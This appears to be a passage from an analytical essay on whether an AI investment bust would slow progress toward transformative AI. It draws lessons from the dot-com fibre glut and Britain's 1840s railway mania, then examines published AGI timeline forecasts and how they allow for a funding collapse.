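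The traffic forecasts were badly wrong. As late as 2000, the carrier WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied both the telecoms and railway booms, told Laser Focus World that traffic might have grown that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since roughly doubled each year. Over three years, traffic grows 4,096-fold if it doubles every quarter but only eightfold if it doubles every year. A company that built for the faster rate would have about 500 times the capacity it needed.

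Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, attribute the crash to investors realising that capacity, both finished and under construction, greatly exceeded traffic. Estimates of the surplus measure different things:

- **Fibre in use.** Ten of the largest American networks had about 40 strands in service and 570 unused in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Deseret News gave a similar share for all fibre in the ground, 5%.
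- **Capacity in use.** The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated in March 2001 that American networks used an average of 3% of their capacity, and later put the 2002 figure at 10.7%. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, a fibre manufacturer objected that critics had misunderstood how carriers use their networks. Traffic is sometimes far above the average, for example. The manufacturer had fibre to sell, but this is a fair point.

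Some economists dispute that companies overbuilt. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that companies owned from those they swapped or leased from each other. It finds signs of excessive expansion, driven by companies' manoeuvring against rivals, only when it counts the swapped and leased routes. This doesn't rule out a glut, because companies that build sensibly for the demand they expect will still have empty fibre if demand falls short.

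Global Crossing, 360networks and several other companies went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground. Odlyzko found that internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year. Traffic used 10.7% of the capacity of the equipment already running, so at that pace it would take a little over three years to fill the rest, and lighting the unused strands would add more capacity. A shortage of local connections to homes and offices limited use more than any shortage of long-distance fibre.

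New construction recovered more slowly. Fibre sales outside China fell from 80 million kilometres in 2000 to 43 million in 2003, then reached 128 million in 2013, according to Hecht's *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry*. If sales grew at a steady rate over that decade, they passed their old peak around 2009.

Fibre technology kept improving, but the pace probably fell. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) reports that the capacity of a single fibre grew 10,000-fold over three decades but only tenfold in the last of them, so annual growth fell from about 41% in the first two decades to 26% in the third. Alferness's *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990* gives a much higher average of about 100-fold per decade over thirty years, but that average can't show whether growth slowed after 2000.

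The bust may not have caused this slowdown. Peter Winzer of Bell Labs told a 2016 conference that growth in fibre capacity had been slowing since 2000 and that fibres had reached the Shannon limit, the most information a noisy channel can carry without errors (IEEE ComSoc, *2016 OCP Summit*, 2016). But a carrier with 14 unused strands for every one in service also had little reason to pay for better equipment. Both explanations cover the same years, so the capacity figures can't distinguish between them.

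### The railway mania

British investors spent heavily on railways for about five years in the 1840s. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, estimates that, relative to the size of the economy, this was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion for the United States when he was writing. Promoters said that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. According to Odlyzko, they typically cost 50% to 100% more than that and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Every £100 of construction therefore earned perhaps £2.50 to £5 a year before running costs, instead of the promised £10.

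An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Yet the network grew from 2,536 miles in 1845 to 6,890 in 1851, because companies finished lines they had already started. The industry's total revenue rose by about 74%, though revenue per mile fell.

The railway network's growth is a better comparison for AI than its size, because AI capabilities have depended on continued growth in compute. Companies added 1,182 miles in 1848 but only 269 in 1851, by which time new investment had nearly stopped. The next great wave of building came in the 1860s and added about as much track as the first (Odlyzko 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

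Britain's railway mania got railways built, but the network might have been better. The historian William Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that the mania produced a very inefficient network that still causes problems today. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally instead.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

In the 1970s, AI research was done by a few laboratories that depended on a few government sponsors and had almost nothing to sell. If investors lost confidence now, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have customers. Expert systems had customers too, but lost them when the upkeep cost more than it was worth. AI companies could lose theirs the same way if businesses keep finding, as in McKinsey's survey, that using more AI doesn't raise their profits.

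AI companies also use far more of their capacity than the telecoms carriers did. Oracle and CoreWeave, for example, had almost no spare capacity in 2026. A glut would require either a large fall in demand or a lot of new capacity arriving at once. A surge of new capacity is possible, and investors in 2000 counted networks under construction as well as finished ones.

Today's largest builders also have other profitable businesses, as IBM and AT&T did when they kept paying for speech recognition and neural networks. Steve Hall of the consultancy ISG argued in Fortune (2025) that an AI winter was a remote possibility because spending was concentrated among chipmakers and hyperscalers. His argument has weakened since, because the five largest builders together now spend more than their operations bring in. Their growing debts also matter because, as Quinn told Harford, a bursting bubble does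 limited damage when banks have stayed out of it, which they did in the 1840s.

The strongest reason to expect a longer slowdown than in telecoms is that AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, while fibre and track last for decades. Alferness explains that carriers could upgrade a well-designed network from 10 to 100 gigabits per second on each wavelength by replacing only the transmitters and receivers at its ends. Data-centre buildings and power connections are AI's closest equivalent to buried fibre, but they make up only about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus. The rest is computing equipment, which developers would have to buy again after a long pause.

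Frontier training also needs continual new funding. After earlier busts, passengers could keep using the railways, and internet traffic could keep doubling for several years, without much new construction. After an AI bust, people could likewise keep using existing models, but developers would have to pay for each new training run. Surplus chips would give their research only a one-off boost.

AI could be very useful and still not earn enough to fund its own progress. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies captured only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, Harford reports, and the rest went mostly to consumers. A railway company that captured little of the value of its line still left the line behind. An AI company in the same position would also leave a usable model, but it might have no money to train a better one.

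Cheaper chips would help AI researchers less after a funding collapse today than they did in the 1990s. Computer prices fell then largely because businesses and households were buying computers for purposes other than AI. AI companies are now among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money to develop the next generation, and computing prices could fall more slowly.

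## How forecasters allow for a slowdown

Many AI forecasts give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Others give a date for transformative AI, which would change the economy and science on a very large scale. A funding collapse should lead forecasters to choose a later date for two reasons. Developers would have less money for chips and researchers, which would delay progress whatever investors believe. The collapse may also be a sign that investors have learned something discouraging about the technology.

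Todd (2024) makes both points in *AI stocks could crash*. He thought a 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, but he didn't say how much of that increase each point accounts for.

Financial losses can also change what developers work on. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to AI 2027 from spring 2025, argues that investors who wanted profits would push companies towards products such as customer-service agents and away from automating AI research. A commenter replied that OpenAI was already doing most of what would raise revenue, so it could improve its profits mainly by cutting research.

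### What a fall in share prices reveals

Share prices crash too often for a crash by itself to be strong evidence that AI progress is slowing. Todd points out that Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later. When he wrote, Nvidia's volatility implied about a 15% chance that the shares would halve within a year, even if the market was pricing them correctly.

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should learn from a crash:

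odds of a stall after the crash = odds before × (chance of a crash if AI is stalling / chance of a crash if it isn't)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is stalling, or odds of 1 to 4. If a crash is twice as likely when AI is stalling, then seeing one raises the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. If the crash follows a rise in interest rates that was equally likely whether or not AI was stalling, the estimate stays at 20%. If it follows a run of disappointing models that was six times as likely if AI was stalling, the estimate rises to 60%.

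The cause of a fall therefore matters much more than its size. The sell-off of 4 December 2026, for example, provided evidence about OpenAI's sales and perhaps about demand for chips, but very little about AI capabilities, which people can test directly.

Some AI investments would fail even if the technology succeeded. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht points out that investors are betting on futures that can't all happen. For example, some are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and others that every country will have its own data centres. When one of these bets fails, nervous investors may sell other AI investments too.

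Investors also probably never priced in AGI. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that Nvidia's high share price made sense only if AI wouldn't soon design chips itself. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* adds that models could justify high share prices by making workers more productive, without doing all human labour. If this is right, a crash would mostly mean that investors expect lower sales in the next few years. To be consistent, a forecaster who expects AGI later because of a crash should also have expected it sooner because of the boom.

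### Why the yearly chance may peak before 2030

Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that developers are most likely to reach AGI while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. The total compute available for AI is growing about threefold a year, and he expects that to continue until at least 2028.

Chip production then becomes an obstacle. AI chips take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so displacing phone chips can't free up much more. New factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, whose output might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

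A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs, and each tenfold increase has the same chance, p, of being enough. Then, approximately:

yearly chance = p × log₁₀(yearly growth in compute)

If p is 20%, the yearly chance is about 10% when compute triples each year and 3.5% when it grows by half. Better algorithms raise both figures, but the ratio between them stays the same if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

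Todd very roughly puts 40% on transformative AI in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. He warns that his estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Someone who accepts them and sees no transformative AI by the end of 2029 would rule out the first scenario. The other two are equally likely, so the chance of transformative AI before 2036 would be 50%.

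These odds imply a yearly chance of transformative AI of about 15% through 2029 and 11% from 2030 to 2035. If the yearly chance had stayed at 15%, the forecast probability of transformative AI before 2036 would be 61%. The yearly chance falls less than in the simple model, presumably because Todd expects growth to slow gradually.

Years without AGI are also evidence that it is hard to build. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a method that treats each year as a trial and lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure. If the count starts in 1956, when researchers first seriously tried to build AGI, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so three more would change the estimate little. Three more years without AGI would matter much more if the forecaster counted growth in compute instead of years, because so much of that growth is recent.

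The yearly chance is not certain to peak. TSMC spent only about $150 billion on capital investment in five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for a much faster expansion of chip production. AI systems might also take over enough research to keep progress going. A funding collapse would make the faster expansion much less likely. It could also slow compute growth before limits on chip production do, which would make the yearly chance peak earlier.

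### A squeeze in numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a constant chance of about 13% of arriving each year, which gives a median wait of five years. The forecaster then allows for a 30% chance of an immediate funding squeeze that doubles the remaining time.

| Years from now | Chance of still no transformative AI, without a squeeze | With a squeeze | With a 30% chance of a squeeze |
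|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 71% | 56% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 25% | 12% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 12.5% | 5% |

Allowing for a possible funding collapse moves the median by only one year, from five to six. The date by which the forecaster is 90% confident moves by five years, from about 17 years away to 22. The chance of waiting more than 20 years nearly doubles, and the collapse accounts for almost two-thirds of those long waits. A forecast that gives only a median therefore leaves out most of the effect.

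Doubling the remaining time is a severe assumption. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, it requires compute growth to halve permanently, and existing contracts would delay the effect. If a squeeze began two years from now, the forecaster's median would be only about seven months later.

### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when developers will have an "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

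The group's August 2026 forecast added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Methods based on revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But all three methods extrapolate from years when funding was growing, so they could all be wrong if that growth stopped.

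The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group gives government intervention as an example of what this assumption excludes, but it also excludes a funding collapse, since a lack of money isn't a technical limit. The model does include slower growth in compute and research staff in later years. Someone apparently on the AI Futures Project team told a reader that this slower growth spreads the late part of the forecast over more years.

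Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A reader who wants to include funding risk has to add it separately. If the chance of reaching this milestone is the same each year until 2030, a 30% risk of a funding squeeze that doubles the remaining time to the milestone lowers his 60% to about 53%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates for a much harder milestone. It defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting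 records. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

In late July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second question is stricter, and its criteria include assembling a model car.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Result | Does it allow for a funding collapse? |
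|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | No |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | 70% before 2036 | Partly: it excludes a major pause but lists an economic crisis as a risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel judges it | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Yes, implicitly |
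| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Yes, implicitly |

The forecast dates for an Automated Coder and for AI that beats professionals in every office job probably differ mostly because the first milestone could be reached long before the second. The gap between the dates therefore can't be used to measure how much the forecasters worry about funding.

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a range of outcomes for 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. The range includes a funding collapse, but it has no probabilities, so planners can't use it to judge how much to prepare for a collapse.

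Survey questions can also leave out a slowdown. An earlier survey of the same panel offered three scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the "slow progress" scenario described something close to AGI. If so, respondents who expected a plateau had no suitable answer, and the results would understate how many people expected one.

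Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. If both forecasts are right, AI could improve a great deal and still disappoint investors who expected it to transform the economy.

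Some of these forecasts are already out of date. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had listed no new timelines forecast since August, so Halstead's numbers predate the autumn sell-offs and OpenAI's stall. Bank of America's November survey covers funding directly, but its question about cuts is limited to six months and doesn't specify how deep or lasting they would be.

### How earlier forecasts have done

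In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people, most with some AI experience, forecast how the field would change during 2025.

| Question | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
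| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, but revenue was almost double the median forecast. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. Half the forecasters expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about as accurate as those of forecasters who expected this later, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whose AGI date to trust.

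Forecasts of slow progress have often quickly proved wrong. In 2022 LeCun said that no amount of text would teach a model that an object moves when someone pushes the table under it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this, though not reliably. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

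Forecasts of very fast progress have also been wrong, though by less. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has advanced at 70–90% of the pace predicted in its own scenario, AI 2027, though the result depends on which measures it includes. The group also says that China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted.

Financial predictions have a mixed record. According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to AI 2027, AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI would be worth about $1 trillion a year later, with only $26 billion in revenue. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, and its first-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $23 billion a year. The reply called these projections somewhat unrealistic and proposed an alternative in which investors would force AI companies to focus on making money within 12 to 18 months. When that period ended in autumn 2026, OpenAI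 was still spending more cash than it took in, and Anthropic was still putting most of its compute budget into research and internal use.

In 2024, a commenter on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* made a more testable forecast, giving at least an 80% chance that within five years there would be a large fall in AI investment and a market crash, both lasting three months or more. If the risk is the same each year, 80% over five years is about 28% a year, which leaves a roughly even chance of reaching late 2026 without a crash. The lack of a crash so far is therefore only slight evidence against the forecast. It is also too early to judge Ord's expectation of appreciable slowing from 2027.

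This record mostly favours people who extrapolated trends, but they made their forecasts while compute was growing several-fold a year. Their success is weak evidence that they would predict progress well after that growth stopped.

### A crash could discredit accurate warnings

Leicht worries that policymakers would read a market fall as proof that AI was never important. Many AI policy experts earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected. After a crash, their opponents could cite the losses against them, even if models were still improving on schedule. Measures against catastrophic risks would be especially vulnerable because they often depend on convincing people that very capable AI is coming soon.

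Todd had raised the same concern in 2024 and added that a crash could reduce donations to AI safety groups, because the wealth of many of their donors depends on AI share prices.

Leicht thinks frontier progress would survive a crash because the largest developers have already secured most of the computing power they need for the next few years. That seems too confident for developers whose suppliers still have to borrow to build that capacity. He also argues that AI investment depends on political support, for example for data-centre permits, so a loss of public confidence could slow the build-out. But contracts could keep new chips arriving for a year or more after a crash, and models could improve quickly while policymakers were least willing to listen to warnings about them.
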